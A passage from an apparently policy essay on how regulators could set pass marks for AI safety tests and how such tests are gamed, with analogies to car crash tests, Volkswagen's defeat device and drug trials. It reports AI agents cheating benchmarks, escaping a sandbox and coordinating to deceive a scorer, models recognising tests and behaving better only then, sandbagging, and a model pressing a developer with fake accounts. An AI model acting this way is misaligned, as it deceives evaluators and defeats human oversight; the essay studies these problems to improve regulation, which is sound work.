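Supporters of testing can reply that regulators can use proxies instead of measuring loss of control directly. Cheating, exceeding permissions and disabling oversight are all visible now and bad in their own right. Gray Swan lists its cheating benchmark under loss of control. Faisal reports that the company's co-founder, Zico Kolter, told TechCrunch that people want to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default".

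Some evidence connects the proxies to the larger danger. Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from an isolated environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, an August report by Stokel-Walker, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

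This evidence supports failing a model that often cheats or breaks out of its limits, but not treating a low rate as proof that people can keep control of the model. A developer might train away the kinds of cheating in the benchmark without changing what the model would do with more power, and a model that recognised the test might behave well only during it. Such an item should therefore be called a test of cheating, and a pass should not count as evidence that the developer has dealt with loss of control.

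### Stolen models and unanswered warnings

Some safety requirements concern the company rather than the model's behaviour, such as securing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. Their framework gives regulators a common scale, but it doesn't grade any named company, so there are no results to base a pass mark on.

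A regulator could test security against theft by hiring a team to try to steal a decoy file. The result would depend on the team's skill and how long it had, and a pass would show only that this team had failed. How much protection is appropriate also depends on how dangerous the model is. Inspectors can check for particular measures, such as encryption or hardware keys for staff accounts, but this would enforce a prescriptive rule without testing whether a thief could succeed.

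A working channel for reporting incidents is much easier to test. The regulator could send a realistic warning at an unannounced time and measure how long it took to reach someone with the power to restrict the model. The EU's Code of Practice already sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, the shortest being two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure. A requirement to acknowledge an urgent warning within 24 hours would be well within even that deadline. A company that failed because of a misdirected email could repeat the drill a week later, so a wrong result would do little harm.

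The Hugging Face attack gives only a rough idea of current performance. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, but the two companies may have been in contact much earlier. A drill would measure their response directly.

### Sorting the candidates

| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests for child sexual abuse material or methods of self-harm | Ready | Agreement is nearly complete and short text tests are repeatable; images and long conversations need separate tests |
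| Cheap, well-known jailbreaks | Ready | Laboratories can run the same attacks on every model, and some competitors already withstand them; the set needs regular replacement |
| Detailed help with biological weapons | Partly ready | Obvious failures are easy to recognise, but no one can link a small difference in scores to real risk; the test needs a second mark for over-refusal |
| Offensive cyber ability | Partly ready | A high score can trigger safeguards, but the ability has legitimate uses and should not be a failure in itself |
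| Cheating or exceeding permissions as an agent | Partly ready | Tests can identify the worst models, but detection methods differ and small samples cannot support a strict limit |
| Loss of control itself | Not ready | There is no agreed measurement or safe threshold; proxies can justify a fail but not a claim of safety |
| Protection of model weights | Not ready | The result depends on the skill of the attackers, and the right level depends on the model |
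| A working incident channel | Ready | A timed drill is cheap and repeatable, and existing reporting deadlines give a basis for the limit |

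## How are required tests gamed, and what reduces it?

A regulator could already set pass marks for blunt requests about child abuse, for well-known jailbreaks and for incident reporting. Once a firm's right to sell depends on the result, it will look for the cheapest way to improve that result, which may do nothing for safety. Test gaming takes four main forms, some of them legal and one sometimes not even deliberate:

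- Designing for the test conditions: the product improves in the situation the test creates, but not in similar situations outside it.
- Detecting the test: the product recognises that a test is under way and behaves better until it ends.
- Choosing what to submit: the firm prepares several versions, or runs the test several times, and shows only the best result.
- Training on the questions: the product learns the right responses to the test questions without learning the skill behind them.

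*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why even honest people drift towards whatever a test measures. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays for those, the worker loses money by spending time on the others, and so neglects them. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results will spend less time on creative thinking if the exam doesn't cover it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may do better to pay a flat wage. A pass mark is a very strong reward, because a firm that misses it can't sell. But the argument depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. If a filter built to catch English requests also catches French ones, a narrow test can improve things it doesn't measure.

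### Designing for the test conditions

The corner-crash test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced in 2012 originally hit only the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. In *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS reports crashing seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, on the passenger side at 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable and two marginal. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, because its structure caved in 13 inches (33 cm) further than on the driver's side.

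The engineers also put two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, through the passenger-side version of an older test, in which a larger part of the front hits the barrier, and both did well. Other countries run that older test on cars with the steering wheel on the right, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen both sides, but nobody else ran the corner test. Two cars are a small sample, but the comparison makes engineering difficulties an unlikely explanation for the weak passenger sides.

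No manufacturer broke a rule, and IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that got improvements onto the road sooner. Drivers did benefit. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that a driver in a vehicle with a good rating was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a vehicle with a poor rating. Passengers missed an improvement that drivers got, but the 2016 tests don't show that passengers were worse off than before, because they compared two sides of the same car, not old cars with new ones.

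The institute responded by testing the passenger side too, starting in 2017, and required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its 2018 top award, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs did so in a later round. The fix required an extra crash test for each model, and closing the gap took five years.

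European fuel figures show the same problem developing more slowly. The EU sets CO2 targets for carmakers based on laboratory measurements. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a paper for the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compares those measurements with emissions in everyday driving. A car's CO2 emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

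The gap between laboratory and road results widened, which means cars were improving faster in the laboratory than on the road. A constant gap would have done little harm, because buyers and regulators could have allowed for it. Earlier ICCT studies attributed much of the widening to carmakers' increasing use of tolerances in the test rules.

In September 2017 the EU began to introduce a more realistic laboratory test. Drivers' own fuel records show that the gap between tested and actual fuel use was about 8% for cars registered in 2018, a large improvement, but 11 to 12% for those registered from 2021 to 2023. Since 2021 new cars have also carried meters that record the fuel they use. Data from these meters in about 8 million cars show a larger gap, which also grew, from 18% to 19% over the same three years.

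Official average emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%, nearly all of it because more people bought electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

Plug-in hybrids are the extreme case. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. A carmaker can benefit from this without cheating, just by selling more plug-in hybrids. The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Measuring real use reveals the gap, but reduces it only if someone acts on the measurements.

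A chatbot can be tested in many more ways than a car. If the official test consists of single requests in English, a developer under pressure will focus on those. The regulator can randomly vary the language, conversation length and style of request so that the developer has to prepare for all of them. But the regulator needs a separate sample for each combination it wants to score reliably.

Drawing the test from real conversations deals with the problem more directly, but it takes a lot of work. If 1 message in 10,000 is a dangerous request, a regulator would have to search about 3 million messages to find 300. Software could do the searching, but it would miss kinds of request it hadn't been trained to recognise. The regulator would also have to read private conversations or rely on the firm to select and anonymise them.

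### Detecting the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect when they were being tested in a laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), drove two Volkswagen diesels on American roads with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", software that detected the official test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

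A better laboratory test might not have caught Volkswagen, because the company could have programmed its software to recognise that test too. Since September 2017 the EU has also required new car models to pass a test on ordinary roads. The rules set ranges for speed, temperature and altitude but not the exact route, so engineers know which conditions a car must handle but can't predict them second by second.

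Road testing has worked fairly well. In 2014 the ICCT found that modern diesels averaged about seven times the European limit on the road. Independent measurements have since found far lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules. Equipment and drivers cost more than a laboratory run, and results vary with traffic and weather. Partly for that reason, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. Cars can still emit more in conditions the test doesn't cover, such as very cold weather.

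AI models can recognise tests as well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 2 December, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports the figure. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and might believe it and behave no differently. The figure would also mean less if the model were equally suspicious during ordinary work. A test would be unreliable if the model suspected it was being evaluated more often during tests than during real use, and acted on the suspicion.

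Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring that. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving almost no estimate of how far awareness shifted those choices, or in which direction. This gap is serious, since a model that double-checks its arithmetic because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that puts off stealing a password for the same reason.

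*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. The researcher gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the sentence and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without it and 7% with it. A regulator with a 25% limit on cheating would have passed Fable 5.2 only when the sentence was included.

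The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the research and reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. However, Schoen and colleagues (2025) added and removed such reasoning and found that this changed how often models took covert actions. The effect probably differs between models, so a regulator would have to measure it for each new one.

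A model can behave differently in a test without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their defeat device. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. Safety training can also increase it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that some of his team's alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. In such cases, an inspector would find no defeat device in the developer's code, and the developer might sincerely believe its own test results.

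Experts can disagree about such results even after seeing the same behaviour. In an evaluation by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would newer models recognising the test.

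A model that recognizes it is being tested can also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes this from a model appearing safer than it is. A law that requires extra safeguards only above a capability threshold would be vulnerable to sandbagging, since a low score would exempt the model from them.

A model's written output no longer reliably shows whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the British institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted in 11.0% of cases that it was being evaluated, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A regulator who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought the problem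 was shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The closest equivalent to a road test is a test that looks like ordinary work. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often there than in the standard version of the tool. Such simulations take skilled staff to build and may not convince next year's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents about how evaluations work then scored as safer, without mentioning that they had recognised a test.

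A regulator could also repeat peralice's comparison, running each test with and without a plain statement that it is a test. This would only double the number of runs, and a large difference in results would be a good reason to distrust a pass. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that the model behaves consistently or that it guessed it was being tested even when it wasn't told. Checks on the model's behaviour with real users are therefore still necessary, and they raise the same privacy problems as drawing test questions from real conversations.

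### Choosing what to submit

Drug companies used to be able to make a medicine look good by selectively publishing the trials that went well. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% were. The FDA had a more accurate picture because companies had to send it the disappointing trials as well.

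AI developers have had similar freedom on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The site ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. The variant Meta publicised, an experimental version tuned for conversation, reached second place. When the site later tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The ranking measured popularity, not safety, and no sale depended on it, so a developer facing a legal pass mark would have a stronger motive to game the test but also more to lose.

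Submitting many variants raises a firm's odds of passing by chance, just as many retakes do. If a firm could enter 27 chatbots that each refuse 93% of dangerous requests, at least one would refuse at least 285 out of 300 about 95% of the time.

Developers always try many variants in private, which is fine if the official test comes afterwards and uses new questions. It becomes a problem when they can use the official test to choose which variant to release. A limit of two attempts per version would remove most of the advantage. The 93% chatbot would then pass about 20% of the time, while a 97% chatbot would fail both attempts in only about one in 2,000 cases. The limit is cheap, but someone still has to judge whether an update is big enough to qualify for two more attempts.

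The regulator should also buy access to the model through an ordinary account and test it again. Doing so would have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions. One person can read 300 answers in about five hours, at a minute each. The method fails if the firm can identify the inspector's account, or if it offers the model only to customers it has vetted. A changed score doesn't prove cheating, since the firm may have updated the service for good reasons. The firm should therefore have to keep each tested version, so that the regulator can run the old and new ones side by side.

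No sampling method helps if a firm can skip the test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. Testing in Britain is voluntary, and a developer can have reasons other than gaming to skip it, so this isn't evidence of gaming. The institute did test a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2, before its release. But a record of only the models developers chose to submit would be as incomplete as the medical journals were, and a mandatory test would fix that for models on the market.

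### Training on the questions

Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which often includes published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and a developer may not know it has happened.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured how much contamination inflates scores in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular school maths benchmark in style and difficulty, then compared scores on the old and new sets. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and some families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little sign of the effect. The study covered arithmetic and is now old, so it doesn't show how much contamination inflates safety scores today, but a regulator could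 copy its method.

In China, coaching chatbots for the official test has become a business. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Stu Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that specialised agencies help AI companies pass. telecomlive.in's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* compares them to exam tutors that help firms train chatbots for the government's censorship requirements. The trade predates the current national standard. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an earlier press article that drew on staff at groups that guide technology companies through the process. Slow reviews give firms a reason to pay for help. In Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou complained that its review had taken several months.

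This kind of coaching is gaming only if the chatbot learns to handle just the questions it practised on, which makes its score misleading. If it practises on 5,000 questions and then handles all similar ones as the regulator wants, it has learned what the test was supposed to teach. To tell which has happened, someone has to ask it new questions on the same subjects.

A regulator could routinely check for coaching by publishing some of its questions and keeping the rest secret. If a chatbot refused 98% of 300 public requests but only 93% of 300 secret ones of equal difficulty, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. A difference between 97% and 95% could be due to chance, so detecting a small amount of coaching would require larger samples.

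Secret test questions don't stay secret for long, because the developer can record them when a regulator sends them to a chatbot running on the developer's computers. The developer could promise not to look at them, or let the regulator run the model on government machines, but few would want to hand over their most valuable asset. The simplest solution is to use each set of questions once. With 50 models tested four times a year, a regulator would need 60,000 new questions annually. At ten minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time writers. Even a small agency could afford that for simple questions, but questions about biological weapons need specialists, who are much scarcer.

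Changing the questions also changes how hard the test is. Exam boards deal with this by repeating a few old questions in each new exam and using them to compare the difficulty of the old and new exams. A regulator could do the same, but the repeated questions are the ones most likely to have leaked.

### Secret questions and a firm's right to know the rule

A firm can fairly object to losing its right to sell because of a rule it wasn't allowed to read. The EU's Court of Justice ordered access to harmonised standards partly because people must be able to find out what the law requires, and a secret pass mark would violate that principle. Secret questions are easier to defend. Learner drivers know the rules of the road and what the examiner marks, but not which junctions they will meet. The road test for cars themselves works in much the same way.

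The regulator would therefore publish the subjects, the grading rules, the pass mark, how it draws the questions and many worked examples. It would keep only the current questions secret. Developers would still have less certainty than toymakers, since anyone can buy the small-parts test cylinder and check a toy at home. A developer whose chatbot is close to the pass mark couldn't be sure of passing, however carefully it prepared.

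Appeals are the hardest part. When an EU institution decides against a firm, EU law generally entitles the firm to see its file and know the reasons, subject to legitimate confidentiality. A firm that failed 20 requests would want to read all 20, because some might have been harmless or badly graded. Once the firm has seen them, the regulator can't use them again, which is tolerable for ordinary requests. For requests about nerve agents, an independent panel could examine the disputed answers in confidence. The firm would have to trust the panel, but someone other than the regulator would check the grading.

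Full publication carries its own risk, even if the questions stay secret. Models trained on descriptions of evaluations can score as safer, so a detailed public account of the test may help the next generation of models pass it. The regulator should accept that risk for the rule itself, because firms need to read the rule to obey it. It has much less reason to publish the simulated companies, accounts and files that testers use to make a test look real.

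### What penalties can and can't deter

Both the United States and the EU had banned defeat devices years before Volkswagen's cars failed emissions tests on the road. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, including a $2.8 billion U.S. criminal fine. But for years hardly anyone measured diesel emissions outside a laboratory, so the chance of discovery must have looked small.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. If cheating saved that company €100 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught was better than one in six. Purchased samples and real-use checks find individual cheats, and without them fines would deter few firms.

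The carmakers that strengthened one side of an SUV or used every tolerance in a fuel test broke no rule, so penalties don't apply to them. Only changing the test can deal with that. Penalties for deception also don't fit cases where a model has learned to recognise tests by itself. A regulator could instead hold the developer responsible regardless of intent, and make it fix or withdraw a model that behaves clearly worse in use than in the test, as product law already does with dangerous toys.

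But a fine should depend on bad behaviour in use, not on a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic published the 43% figure voluntarily, and a fine for a high score would discourage other developers from measuring such awareness. They might also train models to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the published figure but leave inspectors knowing less.

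## Does a floor become a ceiling?

Even a test that nobody can game could reduce safety if developers that used to do more decide that passing is enough. Critics of minimum standards call this a floor becoming a ceiling. It can happen when firms gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, when passing protects them from lawsuits, when a national rule overrides stricter local ones, or when nobody updates the standard.

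### Do firms stop at the threshold?

American refrigerators show how firms respond to a threshold. Federal law caps the electricity a refrigerator of a given size and type may use. To earn the government's voluntary Energy Star label, a model had to use at least 15% less than the cap until April 2008, and at least 20% less after that. In *Bunching with the Stars*, the economist Sébastien Houde found that manufacturers offered many models that only just qualified for the label.

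If the cap for one size is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, a label that requires a 20% saving sets the limit at 400. A manufacturer has a strong reason to cut a model's use from 410 to 400, but little reason to cut it from 400 to 380, because the model would carry the same label either way.

A cluster of products at a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold made any of them worse. Without the label, some of the products at 400 would have used 450, and others might have used 370. The label improved the first group and worsened the second, but a regulator can't tell the groups apart by counting the products on sale. The regulator would need to know what each firm planned before the threshold existed.

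Clustering also does less harm if regulators keep raising the threshold. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the early 1970s and about 500 by 2001. During that time, California and then the federal government tightened their limits on refrigerator energy use several times.

There is a little evidence about AI. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework but doesn't say how good it must be. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a bare document describing its precautions in general terms, while its competitors typically publish much more. Only xAI has therefore stopped near the legal minimum, though most of the others were publishing frameworks before the law required it.

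A regulator can weaken the incentive to stop at the pass mark by publishing scores, so customers can see which chatbots did better than the minimum. Officials can also ask for more than the published pass mark, as provincial regulators in China reportedly do.

### Why a minimum can push better firms up

Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) shows how a minimum standard can improve even products that already exceed it. In his model, two firms choose how good to make their products and then compete on price. If the products were identical, customers would buy the cheaper one, and a price war would eliminate both firms' profits. One firm therefore makes a good product and the other a basic one. A minimum standard forces the second firm to improve its basic product, which narrows the difference in quality, and the first firm then improves its own product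 to restore some of that difference.

Suppose customers differ in how much they care about quality. Each would pay $\theta$ times a product's quality, where $\theta$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the better product has quality $H$ and the weaker one $L$, competition leads to these prices:

$$p_H = \frac{2H(H-L)}{4H-L}, \qquad p_L = \frac{L(H-L)}{4H-L}.$$

Both prices fall to zero as $L$ approaches $H$, which is the price war the firms want to avoid. Suppose also that developing a product of quality $s$ has a one-time cost of $s^2/200$ per potential customer, and that supplying each extra customer costs nothing. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum quality of 8.

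| | No minimum | Minimum of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker product's quality | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Better product's quality | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Weaker product's price | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Better product's price | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| Share of customers who buy either product | 79% | 81% |

The better product improves, though by much less than the weaker one, and its price falls. The better firm loses about a fifth of its profit, so in this model a market leader has no reason to ask for a mild minimum standard.

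With a minimum of 10, the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. The remaining firm lowers its quality slightly, to 25.0, raises its price to 12.5 and sells to only half the customers. Its profit is 28% higher than with no minimum. If a leading AI developer asks for a demanding test, the regulator should therefore check whether the developer's smaller competitors could afford to pass it.

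Ronnen's result assumes that customers can see quality and differ in how much they value it, that most of the cost comes from developing the product rather than supplying it, and that firms compete on price. Tommaso Valletti showed in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) that a minimum standard reduces total welfare if firms instead compete by choosing how much to produce.

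V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011) that stricter minimum staffing standards in the United States reduced the number of child care centres, especially in poorer areas, but raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. This is some evidence from a real market for both the benefit in Ronnen's model and the risk that firms leave.

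The assumption about costs fits AI fairly well, because a developer trains a model once and then serves millions of people with it, although safety filters add some cost to every answer. The assumption that customers can see quality fits badly. Customers also have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people, so a developer gains little by offering better safeguards than its competitors.

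### How car ratings created competition above the legal minimum

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing body backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first crash-safety ratings in 1997. Its frontal test ran at 64 km/h, while the EU's legal test, which applied to new types of car from October 1998, ran at 56 km/h. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the Euro NCAP crash involved about 31% more energy.

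Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, then the highest rating. The Volvo S40 earned four stars within months. In 2001, after Euro NCAP added a fifth star, the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. Neither car needed any stars to go on sale, so the legal minimum did not stop carmakers from competing to exceed it.

Cars with higher ratings also do better in real crashes. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall (2002) compared cars that had collided with each other in Sweden and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in those with two stars or no rating. Anders Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) found that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. The risk of death or serious injury was 23% lower,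 with a much smaller margin.

These figures show that cars with higher ratings protect people better, but not how much of the improvement the ratings caused. Carmakers were adding airbags and stronger bodies in the same years for other reasons, including new laws and competition in other countries. Lie and Tingvall worked for the Swedish road authority, which helped found Euro NCAP.

Ratings don't replace a legal minimum either. In 2017 the Fiat Punto became the first car to get no stars from Euro NCAP, and Fiat could still sell it. Much the same design had earned five stars in 2005. Euro NCAP had since raised its requirements, and Fiat had not improved the car enough to meet them. A pass from 2005 would not have shown this.

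FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker are early versions of a similar system for AI. But a car's crash rating concerns the buyer's own safety, so AI ratings are more likely to make developers compete to give accurate medical answers or stop AI agents from deleting users' files than to prevent their models from helping someone make nerve agents.

### Does passing a test protect a firm in court?

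In the United States, meeting a safety regulation usually doesn't protect a firm from liability. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatements*, summaries of the law that many state courts follow, a jury can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care or a sound design. The jury can still decide that a careful firm would have done more. Breaking a safety regulation hurts a firm's case much more than complying helps it.

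In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded the passenger $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, even though the federal fuel-system standard at the time included no rear-crash test. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 1981. Manufacturers that know such a verdict is possible have a reason to look for dangers the official test leaves out.

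Texas and Michigan have made exceptions. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the harm. The victim can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator. Michigan went further in 1996 by protecting makers of federally approved drugs from almost all product liability claims, but it repealed that protection in 2023.

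Congress created another exception by barring states from adding requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court has applied this bar differently depending on whether federal regulators had examined the safety of the device itself. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part that regulators had cleared mainly because it resembled an older device. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a heart catheter that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. A 300-request chatbot test does examine safety, but only a small part of it, and a grader can read all the answers in about five hours.

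Some evidence from medicine suggests that people adjust to the level of care the courts accept. Some American states used to judge doctors against local practice and later switched to national practice. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Michael Frakes estimated that the switch closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a state's treatment rates and the national average. Rates moved towards the average from above as well as below, so doctors who had been doing more than the average did less. If courts treated a pass as proof of sufficient care, AI developers who had been doing more than the test required might also do less.

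California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have given developers this kind of protection. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could then have used its certificate as an affirmative defence. To defeat the claim this way, the developer would mainly have had to prove that it held the certificate.

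Supporters could fairly point out that certification was voluntary, so developers needed something in return for submitting to outside checks. Lawsuits are also slow, and juries may struggle to judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. But developers could have picked the most lenient private certifier, as makers of medical devices can in the EU.

The danger would be greater with a pass/fail test, because a chatbot below the required refusal rate can still pass by luck if its developer repeats the test enough times. A legal defence would then protect the developer against claims from people the chatbot harmed. A narrower law could limit the defence to hazards the test covers and remove it if the developer knew of a danger or gave the certifier misleading information. It could also let victims argue that the test was inadequate, as Texas does.

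Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) rejects such protection, proposing that compliance with a federal law should bring no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law.

The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat passing and failing differently. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury that occurred, courts must presume it is defective unless the maker shows otherwise. Meeting the requirements helps the maker's case but is a complete defence only if obeying the law caused the defect.

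### When a national minimum overrides stricter rules

William Buzbee's *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) argues that a federal floor is much safer than a federal ceiling when regulators make mistakes. A floor sets a minimum level of protection but leaves states, cities and courts free to require more, so they can correct a weak federal rule. A ceiling prohibits them from requiring more, so a mistake or successful lobbying binds the whole country until the federal government changes the rule.

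Two Supreme Court cases about seat belts and airbags show how hard it can be to tell whether Congress has created a floor or a ceiling. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree while wearing a seat belt. She argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal rules at the time required only some new cars to have automatic protection, and carmakers could choose airbags or other devices. The Court rejected her claim by five votes to four because regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual introduction, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have interfered with that plan.

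*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a woman who died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that position. The Court let her family's claim proceed, without a dissenting vote, because regulators had offered the choice mainly to save money and did not need carmakers to keep using both kinds of belt.

The two cases involved different versions of the same standard, issued under a federal statute that preserved liability for firms that complied. Yet the outcome depended on why regulators had given carmakers a choice, which a victim's family could hardly have known before going to court. A law on AI tests could avoid this uncertainty by expressly stating whether states and courts may require more than the test does.

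Mortgages provide some evidence of what can happen when a federal rule displaces stricter state laws. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from most state laws against predatory lending. Lei Ding and colleagues (2012) compared these banks with lenders that the state laws still covered. In states with strong laws, some kinds of mortgage from the exempt banks became more likely to default. This is evidence against overriding state laws while providing little federal protection, but it doesn't show what happens when a strong federal rule replaces weak state ones.

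EU rules usually set both a floor and a ceiling. A country can't keep out a toy that meets EU requirements just because it prefers a stricter limit, although it can act against a dangerous one. The AI Act similarly prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. A single country would therefore find it hard to strengthen a weak EU-wide test for AI.

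### What happens when nobody updates the standard

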